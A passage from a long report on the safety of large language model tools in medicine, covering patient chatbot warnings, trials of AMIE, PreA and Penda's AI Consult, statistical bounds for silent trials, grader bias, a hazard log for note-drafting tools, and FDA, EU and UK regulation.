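Restoring the old disclaimers would probably achieve little, since "AI can make mistakes" gives the patient nothing to check. Under the rule for showing flags, a warning is worth the reader's attention only if it is likely to lead someone to catch the error. For a patient, that likelihood depends on what they can observe, find at home or ask someone about.

**A symptom that needs urgent care.** A patient can't tell whether a headache is caused by a bleed around the brain, but can tell whether it came on suddenly and is the worst they have ever had. A chatbot warning that names those signs and says to call an ambulance would still protect someone who forgot to mention them. The warning should come first in the answer and shouldn't depend on equipment the patient may not own. The ketoacidosis advice in the replication study avoided depending on equipment by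 sending patients to hospital if they couldn't measure their ketones.

A chatbot can say "This advice assumes that you don't take a blood thinner" so that the patient knows what the answer depends on and can supply a missing fact. Asking the patient directly is better, because the model can then change its advice. This addresses the incomplete first messages in the Oxford study. Access to medical records could also fill some gaps, though a record won't contain a symptom that began this morning. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* covers a feature that OpenAI announced in July 2026.

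A chatbot might tell someone with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The patient may have no reason to doubt this, but the pharmacy label should say once a week. A useful warning would tell the patient to compare the dose with the label and, if they differ, to ask the pharmacist before taking any. The warning works regardless of the model's confidence in the wrong dose, provided that the software shows it with every answer about methotrexate.

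Researchers have tested warnings about specific health risks much less than general ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that compares a generic disclaimer with messages that name specific health risks and explain how they arise. The experiment measures people's trust and their confidence in deciding whether to rely on an answer. A study of whether patients go to the right place for care would be more useful, since a warning can make people more confident without improving their choices.

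### Where care is scarce

The case for these chatbots is strongest for people who would otherwise get no advice. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the tools' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a relative's. NOHARM's finding on the harm of recommending nothing supports his claim that the advice is better than nothing, but it doesn't show that patients would follow the advice correctly.

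In the Oxford study, chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as people using other sources. This result is less discouraging than it first appears, because everyone in the control group could use the NHS website, which is free and written for the public. A chatbot may help more when people have no such source in their own language or can't work out what to do from general information, but the study didn't test either group.

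*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review of tools already in use, found that they recommended too little care in 2% to 17.2% of cases and too much in 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event that the tool had caused, but studies of a few hundred people can easily miss rare deaths. One study found that patients reached appropriate care sooner during a COVID-19 surge. The review covers AI triage tools in general, so its results may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

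Over-referral also does more harm where care is scarce. For a needless appointment, a patient may lose a day's wages and travel a long way, and someone else may wait longer to be seen. In the ChatGPT Health test, mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work did not significantly change how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care. That is right for an emergency, but a patient who can't reach a doctor within two days also needs to know what to do in the meantime and which changes would justify the journey.

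Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, discourages people from using chatbots to decide whether something is an emergency. He recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards, when a clinician can still correct a mistake. This is sensible advice for people who have a doctor, but it offers little to people who use a chatbot because they don't have one.

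## Testing and safety cases before clinical use

A hospital, unlike a patient at home, can test a tool before anyone relies on it. The hospital needs to know how often the tool's output is dangerously wrong and how many of those errors would reach patients, and no single test can measure both.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How models compare on the same cases | Whether local patients resemble those cases, and what clinicians do with the answers |
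| Silent trial | How often the output is wrong for the hospital's own patients | Whether clinicians would catch the errors or follow the good advice |
| Simulation with planted errors | What share of known errors clinicians catch | How often such errors occur in practice |
| Supervised pilot | Whether the tool works in a real clinic, and which problems are common | Rare harms, and safety without the supervisor |
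| Randomized trial | Whether the tool changes care or patients' health | Harms too rare for the size of the trial, other settings, later versions |
| Monitoring after launch | Rare harms, new problems and gradual changes | Whether the tool caused a change, if there is no comparison group |

A silent trial and a simulation together give a first estimate of how many errors will go undetected, and a pilot can then test that estimate in real use.

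### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a silent trial finds no severe errors in n cases. The true rate could still be above zero. If each case independently has probability p of containing a severe error, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases, the true rate of severe errors could be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. If the reviewers find one severe error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 4,750 cases to support the same claim.

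The rule assumes that the cases are independent and typical of how staff will use the tool. Notes from the same few doctors tend to contain similar errors, so 3,000 of them provide less information than 3,000 from different doctors. Repeated answers provide even less. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies in 128 responses, which would give a bound of 2.3%, but those responses covered only four conditions.

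Someone also has to check each case carefully enough to judge it free of errors. At 20 seconds per sentence, checking 3,000 notes of 29 sentences each would take about 480 hours.

### A supervised pilot in Boston

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors received the transcript and a summary.

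A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, the chat caused serious distress, there was potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to review the data and check that the supervision worked. A review this small can reveal a faulty procedure, but finding no problems in ten conversations doesn't rule out a problem that occurs in a quarter of all conversations.

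The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in with comments three times. They asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come. A patient using AMIE alone might not get the kind of information in the first two comments.

There were no stops in 100 conversations, so the upper bound on the rate of stops is about 3%. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. The 3% bound combines both models, and the bound for each one separately is about 6%.

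AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%), and its first choice matched that diagnosis for 55 (56%). The doctors had access to the list before the visit, so it could have influenced the final diagnosis. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

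The study had no comparison group and left out many of the riskier cases. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. Participants also had to speak English and use a computer. The results support a larger supervised study, but they don't show that AMIE is safe without a supervisor.

### A randomized trial in China

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for the specialist. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or go straight to one of 111 specialists.

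Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Specialists spent about 11 of the 76 seconds saved on the longer report. The patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Because the trial assigned patients at random, PreA very likely caused the shorter consultations.

Specialists rated the PreA reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the reports from the group without PreA. But the reports from that group gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored better. Patients also found communication easier with PreA, though they knew whether they had used it.

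None of the three main outcomes measured errors or patients' health, so the trial can't show whether the shorter consultations missed anything. PreA's reports conflicted with the specialists' notes in only 2.8–5.7% of cases, depending on the topic. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the specialists had read the reports first, and about a quarter or more of the notes had no entry to compare.

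### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the officers' notes during the visit and suggest corrections.

#### A clean audit and a larger review

In the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians clicked a button to request advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases in 2024. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team rated none of the responses in the other 99 unsafe, which puts the upper bound on the rate of unsafe responses at about 3%.

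*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the study that found false content in 3.4% of responses, examined the same version. Its physician panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8%), including 37 (2.5%) that raised major safety concerns. If the audit had used the same standards on similar cases, it would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no potentially harmful recommendations, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. The chance of finding no major safety concerns would have been about 8%, so a clean audit of this size doesn't rule out a major safety problem in one of every 40 responses.

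The notes clinicians wrote before consulting the tool had more problems, with 547 (37%) raising a safety concern. The tool helped reduce or remove a risk in 118 cases, but clinicians adopted at least part of its harmful advice in 67. Follow-up found no patients harmed by that advice.

#### Fewer errors in the notes

The second version runs automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave this version to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, in a study of nearly 40,000 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). OpenAI funded the study, and several of the authors work there.

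Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

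The raters judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some apparent errors in the group without the tool may have been steps that clinicians took but didn't record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger standard at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians there examined and treated the same patients before comparing care plans made with and without a model's feedback, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

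Among the Kenyan patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered.

AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. One of these clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts that were kept hidden. Showing the alerts might have helped, but about 40% of visits in that group (more than 7,000) ended with an unresolved red alert, so a clinician might not have recognised this patient's alerts as more urgent than the rest. Researchers who plan a silent trial should still decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the hidden output in time to act on it.

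#### No clear change in patients' health

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

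Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group.

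Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, with diagnoses and treatment plans that expert reviewers were more likely to find appropriate. Better notes may eventually lead to better health, but this trial doesn't show that they did so within two weeks.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. The experts thought 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, so ignoring good advice was apparently a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

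Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They cite an estimate that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, and the trial's own allowance for similarity among patients of the same clinician, the upper bound on the rate of serious events is about 1 in 1,000, counting only those that reviewers could trace to the tool. The researchers' statement in the discussion that the trial can't rule out rare harms is a better guide than their description of the assistance as safe in the summary.

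### Checking automatic graders

A hospital that can't spare 480 hours of clinicians' time may want a model to do the checking. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the Kenyan notes with the same instructions as the physicians. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly better than two physicians' ratings agreed with each other. But GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors and o3's showed 19.1%, while the physicians' showed 12.7%.

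Agreement between physicians was a low standard here, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. The researchers also suspect that the graders favoured notes that another model had helped to write. A small bias of this kind can greatly exaggerate a tool's benefit. Suppose 50% of notes written without the tool contain an error, compared with 45% of those written with it, a relative reduction of 10%. If a grader catches every error in the first group but misses a tenth of those in the second, the measured rate for the second group will be 40.5%, and the relative reduction will appear to be 19%.

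Graders also differ greatly in severity. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score the potential harm of 2,849 answers to medical questions, and one of the five had also written the answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave factual errors and similar problems 0.4 times the panel's average score, while Gemma 3 scored social harms such as stereotyping at about twice the average. Using the middle score reduces the influence of one unusual grader, but it doesn't help when most of them miss the same error.

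Clinicians should label a random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's grades. The sample has to include outputs the grader passed, to show which errors it misses. If the hospital is comparing notes written with and without AI, it should calculate the grader's accuracy separately for each.

An imperfect grader also increases the number of cases needed. If it catches a share s of severe errors, and clinicians confirm that none of its flags is a severe error, the upper bound becomes

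3/(n × s)

The better checker that Fox and colleagues tested flagged about 37% of the notes that contained an omission. At that sensitivity, showing that severe omissions affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes would require checking about 8,100 notes instead of 3,000.

### A safety case for a note-drafting tool

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards that provide a model for a safety case. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 then requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or clinic, to assess the risks of its own set-up. The main documents are a *hazard log*, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

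NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. They predate today's language models, and the review acknowledges that they don't adequately cover AI or ambient voice tools. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists a public consultation on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

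A clinic's safety case for a tool that drafts visit notes from recordings could make this claim: "For routine adult visits in English, version 3 of the tool, with its current flags, is acceptably safe if the clinician who saw the patient reviews and signs the note the same day. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed notes will contain a severe error." The claim doesn't cover children, interpreted visits or notes that a colleague signs for the clinician.

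| Hazard | Controls | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug or dose | Comparison with the medication list, flags on mismatches, clinician's review | Silent trial, and a simulation with planted dose errors | New prescriptions that aren't on the list yet |
| Missing symptom, allergy or follow-up | Checklist drawn from the transcript, clinician's review | Comparison of complete recordings with notes | Facts that the checklist and the clinician both miss |
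| Invented cause or examination finding | Link from each statement to the transcript, flag if nothing matches | Real errors collected in the silent trial | False statements that resemble something the patient said |
| Note filed under the wrong patient | Patient's name and appointment shown at signing | Tests with late arrivals and swapped appointments | Patients with similar names |
| Clinician signs without reading | Training, protected time, random audits | Planted errors in simulation, audits of signed notes | Hurried reviews at the end of a clinic |
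| Tool or flags stop working | Visible warning, return to manual notes | Rehearsal of an outage | Notes written late from memory |

The clinic then has to show that the controls work together. Suppose the silent trial finds 12 severe errors in 3,000 drafts, or 4 per 1,000, and clinicians miss 20 of 100 planted errors. The estimate for signed notes is 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 severe errors per 1,000, but it is too uncertain to support a claim of fewer than 1 per 1,000. The 95% upper bounds are about 6.5 per 1,000 for the drafts and 28% for the missed errors, which multiply to 1.8 per 1,000. A supervised pilot in which a second clinician checks the signed notes against the recordings would give more direct evidence. About 3,000 notes without a severe error would support the claim.

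Comparing the tool's notes with notes that clinicians write unaided is also important, since those contain errors too. Showing that the tool reduces severe errors from 2 to 1 per 1,000 notes would take roughly 23,500 notes in each group. A single clinic would do better to compare a more common outcome, such as all errors that could change treatment.

#### Evidence for the flags

The flags need separate evidence because an accurate drafting tool can have a poor error detector, and clinicians may check unflagged text less carefully. The quality of flags can also vary within one product. AI Consult's colour signals helped clinicians find errors in treatment but not in the choice of tests. Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54.0% of those with yellow and still 33.6% of those with green. For the choice of tests, error rates were about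 30% whatever the colour.

The 3/n rule also applies to detectors. If a detector catches all 30 real severe errors in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. At 4 severe errors per 1,000 drafts, collecting 30 would take about 7,500 drafts. Planted errors are quicker to produce but may be easier to detect. The clinic should also compare clinicians' reviews with and without the detector's flags, because even a good detector can fail to improve the signed notes.

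#### Monitoring and withdrawal

Incident reports alone will miss most errors. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten-week study, while the physician raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits they reviewed. Penda also tracks the share of visits in which a red alert remains unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% to 20% after Penda coached them, showed them how they compared with colleagues and fixed technical problems.

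This measure helps find alerts that clinicians don't see or read. Making it a target could lead clinicians to accept bad advice, since about 4% of the red alerts in the later trial were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician could also clear an alert by changing the note without changing the care. The clinic therefore needs random audits by people who compare the signed notes with the recordings.

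The safety case should state in advance when the clinic will stop using the tool. Suitable conditions might be:

- The monthly audit of 300 signed notes finds two or more severe errors.
- A severe error reaches a patient because one of the controls failed.
- The share of flagged statements changes sharply without explanation.
- The supplier changes the model before the clinic has tested the new version.

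If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first condition would stop the tool by chance about once in 27 months. If the rate has risen to 1 in 100, the same condition would have about an 80% chance of detecting the problem in any given month. Auditing 300 notes takes about 50 hours, which the clinic has to include in the cost of the tool.

#### When the model changes

The 3,000 clean notes are evidence about the model version that produced them. A new model may make fewer errors overall but more of the kind that the clinic's staff tend to miss. It can also disrupt the system that flags possible errors, as Bedi and colleagues found when theirs flagged far more sentences in summaries written by newer models.

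Smaller changes can matter as much as replacing the model, as Asgari and colleagues found when they changed the prompt and workflow but kept the same model. New transcription software or a different flagging threshold could also affect the results.

After an update, the test of swapped appointments still counts if the part of the software it covers is unchanged. The clinic has to repeat the tests of drafting errors, flags and clinicians' reviews, and it can begin by running the new version silently on the same visits as the old one. If the supplier can't keep the old version available during those tests, the clinic should go back to manual notes until the tests are finished.

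## What regulators require and who is responsible

A clinic can choose how strictly to test a tool, but the law determines what the manufacturer must prove before selling it and who may have to compensate an injured patient. In the United States, many tools for clinicians need no review before sale, on the assumption that a clinician can check the tools' advice. European law has no such exemption. No general rule in the US, EU or Britain requires software to mark the statements most likely to be wrong.

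### When software becomes a medical device in the United States

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so using a language model doesn't by itself make a product a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III) (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

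In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
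4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies these criteria. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis of the earlier January version by the law firm Cooley, the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In 2022, the FDA had said that software must offer more than one recommendation to escape those rules. The change suits language models, which often give one answer. But whether only one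 option is appropriate is a clinical judgement, which the model may get wrong.

The guidance lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify for the exemption. Ambient scribes may also fall outside device law, since Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists clinical documentation among the uses that may not be device functions. So two of the most common uses of language models in hospitals can reach clinicians without FDA review.

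Software that gives recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk products. The status of general chatbots is less clear because it depends on intended use. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Hall Render advises companies to consider a product's realistic outputs as well as its stated purpose.

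### Whether a cited answer meets the test

Suppose a doctor asks which drug to give a patient with high blood pressure and kidney disease. The tool recommends one in fluent prose and links to a guideline. It has used no images or signals, and its user is a professional, so the fourth criterion is probably the hardest to meet. The FDA recommends several kinds of information for meeting it:

| What the FDA recommends | Does the citation supply it? |
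|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | No |
| The information the software needs, and its required quality | No |
| How the developers built and tested the software, with results | No |
| The underlying sources, with a date or version where relevant | Yes, if the citation is genuine and complete |
| The patient's relevant facts, and what is unknown or missing | No, unless the answer adds them |

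A citation alone therefore does not satisfy the FDA's guidance. A developer could provide the remaining information in the product's labelling and on the screen, and the FDA also accepts other approaches that allow independent review.

The "basis" of a language model's answer is harder to identify. On one view, it is the guideline, since a doctor can read it and decide whether the advice follows, as they could with a colleague's suggestion. On a stricter view, the basis includes whatever led the model to choose a particular drug for a particular patient. The guidance favours showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

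Whether a tool is exempt also depends on where its information comes from. In one example from the guidance, software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings remains a device if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". A tool that answers only from current guidelines has a better claim to the exemption than one that fills gaps from its training text, but a reader may not be able to tell whether a particular sentence came from the guidelines or the training text.

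Whether software legally counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to enable, so evidence that doctors accept wrong answers doesn't automatically make it one. But that evidence is still relevant to whether independent review is realistic. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians resisted only about a third of wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need to do usability testing. A convincing test would include wrong answers with plausible citations and count how many the clinicians rejected.

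The FDA also excludes software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A question-answering tool could therefore qualify if its maker intends it for routine clinic visits, but not if the maker intends it for emergencies. Cooley criticised the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aeronautics article. The later trials in mammography and diagnosis are much more relevant, and they suggest that the concern is justified even outside emergencies.

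Current US device rules come closest to requiring software to show uncertainty when they recommend displaying "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. The notice "kidney function not recorded" would fit. But missing data is different from a high chance that the software's recommendation is wrong, and the guidance doesn't call for an error probability or a flag on each doubtful statement. It also can't help when the software makes no recommendation, because there is then no basis for one to review.

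### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

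The FDA has little experience with medical devices that use language models. The Congressional Research Service says the agency doesn't appear to have authorized any. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025, with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may differ on what counts as a language-model device, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol.

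#### The two axes of risk

The first axis is how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the paper's examples:

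| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Wording alone doesn't move a product to a lower-risk position. Hall Render reports that an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA is considering how to treat conversations that begin with general information and move towards instructions. For tools that tell people how urgently to seek care, the paper treats both too little and too much urgency as potential harms.

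Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The FDA asks a similar question about generalists who use a tool outside their specialty.

Lenz compares the axes to a standard way of assessing device risk, which multiplies the probability of harm by its severity. More independent software has less oversight, so its errors are more likely to cause harm. But the presence of a human reviewer is only a rough guide to that probability. In the simulation with draft replies, for example, physicians stopped only about a third of the faulty drafts. A regulator would need to measure how many errors reviewers catch before giving a product much credit for human review.

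#### Evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, including its prompts, retrieval and interface, because the underlying model's scores can't show how the product behaves. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in realistic use, which could include tests on past patients' data, silent trials, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Riskier products would need more evidence, but not every product would need a prospective study.

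Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks could cover. One is calibration, uncertainty and when to defer to a clinician. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure, and refusing too often would also count against a product. If the FDA adopted this, manufacturers would have to show that their software's answers convey uncertainty appropriately. They could apparently still choose how to display that uncertainty, and a product could pass with cautiously worded answers that don't flag individual statements.

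How safe a product appears could depend on what it is compared with. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the options include a panel of clinicians, typical clinical performance, and the care a patient would probably receive without the device, which may be none. The FDA also suggests that some products should be tested with the clinician and software together. This would show whether clinicians ignore good advice from a product that does well alone.

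After a product goes on sale, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The paper discusses whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. Innolitics, a consultancy for device manufacturers, strongly supports this tradeoff because premarket studies are expensive and test only one version. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar tradeoffs before but has been reluctant to make them.

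Trials can miss rare harms, so we have to rely on monitoring to some extent. But relying on it makes sense only if someone actively looks for errors, since staff at the Kenyan clinics reported very few of the problems that reviewers found.

A device manufacturer may not control changes to the underlying model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect these changes and which ones need its approval. It also suggests a voluntary file in which a model's developer could confidentially give the agency information about training data, known failures and updates. The device manufacturer would still have to prove that its product is safe.

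### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Reuter (2026) says in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Provider groups focused more on accountability and want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

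The providers' argument is strong for defects that only a developer can find, such as a change in the model or a weakness in its training. It is weaker for problems that depend on the hospital, such as wrong access settings, unusual patients or staff with no time to check. The two NHS clinical safety standards already divide the work between developers and hospitals in this way.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence gathering. It opposes using them to create a new classification system or to automatically trigger a particular approval route. It fears that small differences in how a company describes a product could lead to very different obligations, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. The Chamber agrees that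 a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but wants the FDA to publish objective criteria and worked examples.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The first is clearly less dangerous, because a clinician has a chance to correct it. But in the Oxford study, members of the public were barely better than chance at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions. When no professional will see the answer before the patient acts, there is good reason to assume by default that the risk is higher.

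The Chamber prefers test evidence about specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which could suggest human-like ability. It wants evaluations to identify where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainties remain. This would help hospitals choose a product, but a doctor reading a single answer would still need to know whether that answer is doubtful.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. As in the United States, the manufacturer's intended purpose determines whether software is a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in class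 IIa or above before they are sold.

In the EU, software isn't exempt from medical device rules just because a clinician can review its advice. The FDA lists warnings about dangerous drug interactions among the functions that can be exempt, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, under the previous law, that software that uses a patient's data to check prescriptions for such interactions is a medical device. Scribes and summary tools are harder to classify. Software that only stores or transmits a record isn't a device, but software that summarizes a record by picking out facts to guide treatment could be.

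The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks and to tell users about those that remain, including limitations and warnings. For diagnostic devices, manufacturers must also state the limits of accuracy. These duties apply to the product as a whole, so a manufacturer that reports a 2% error rate in the manual can comply even if the software doesn't show which outputs are likely to be wrong.

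The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. The system's design must let the people overseeing it interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. These duties come closer than device law to requiring that a system show its uncertainty. A manufacturer could use confidence scores or flags to comply, but the Act doesn't specifically require either.

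These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the 2024 text, they start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028. A separate proposal the next month would exempt devices from most of the Act's direct high-risk requirements. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear that the user is dealing with AI unless this is obvious, but this disclosure does not indicate whether an answer is reliable.

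### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces device rules from 2002 that are based on older EU law. These rules place much software in the lowest class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The rules are still changing. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and US officials discussed new frameworks for generative AI at an industry conference in Boston.

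Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is probably a medical device, while software that only turns speech into text probably isn't. NHS England expects suppliers of the summarising products to have at least Class I status with the MHRA and to meet the NHS clinical safety standards. A note-drafting tool may therefore need device registration in England while falling outside FDA oversight in the United States.

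Class I status is weak evidence of accuracy, because no independent body has to check the manufacturer's claim. The scribe guidance relies heavily on staff to review and correct each note before using it. A hospital could decide in its safety case that flags are necessary, but neither the device rules nor the guidance generally requires them.

### Who is liable when a clinician signs

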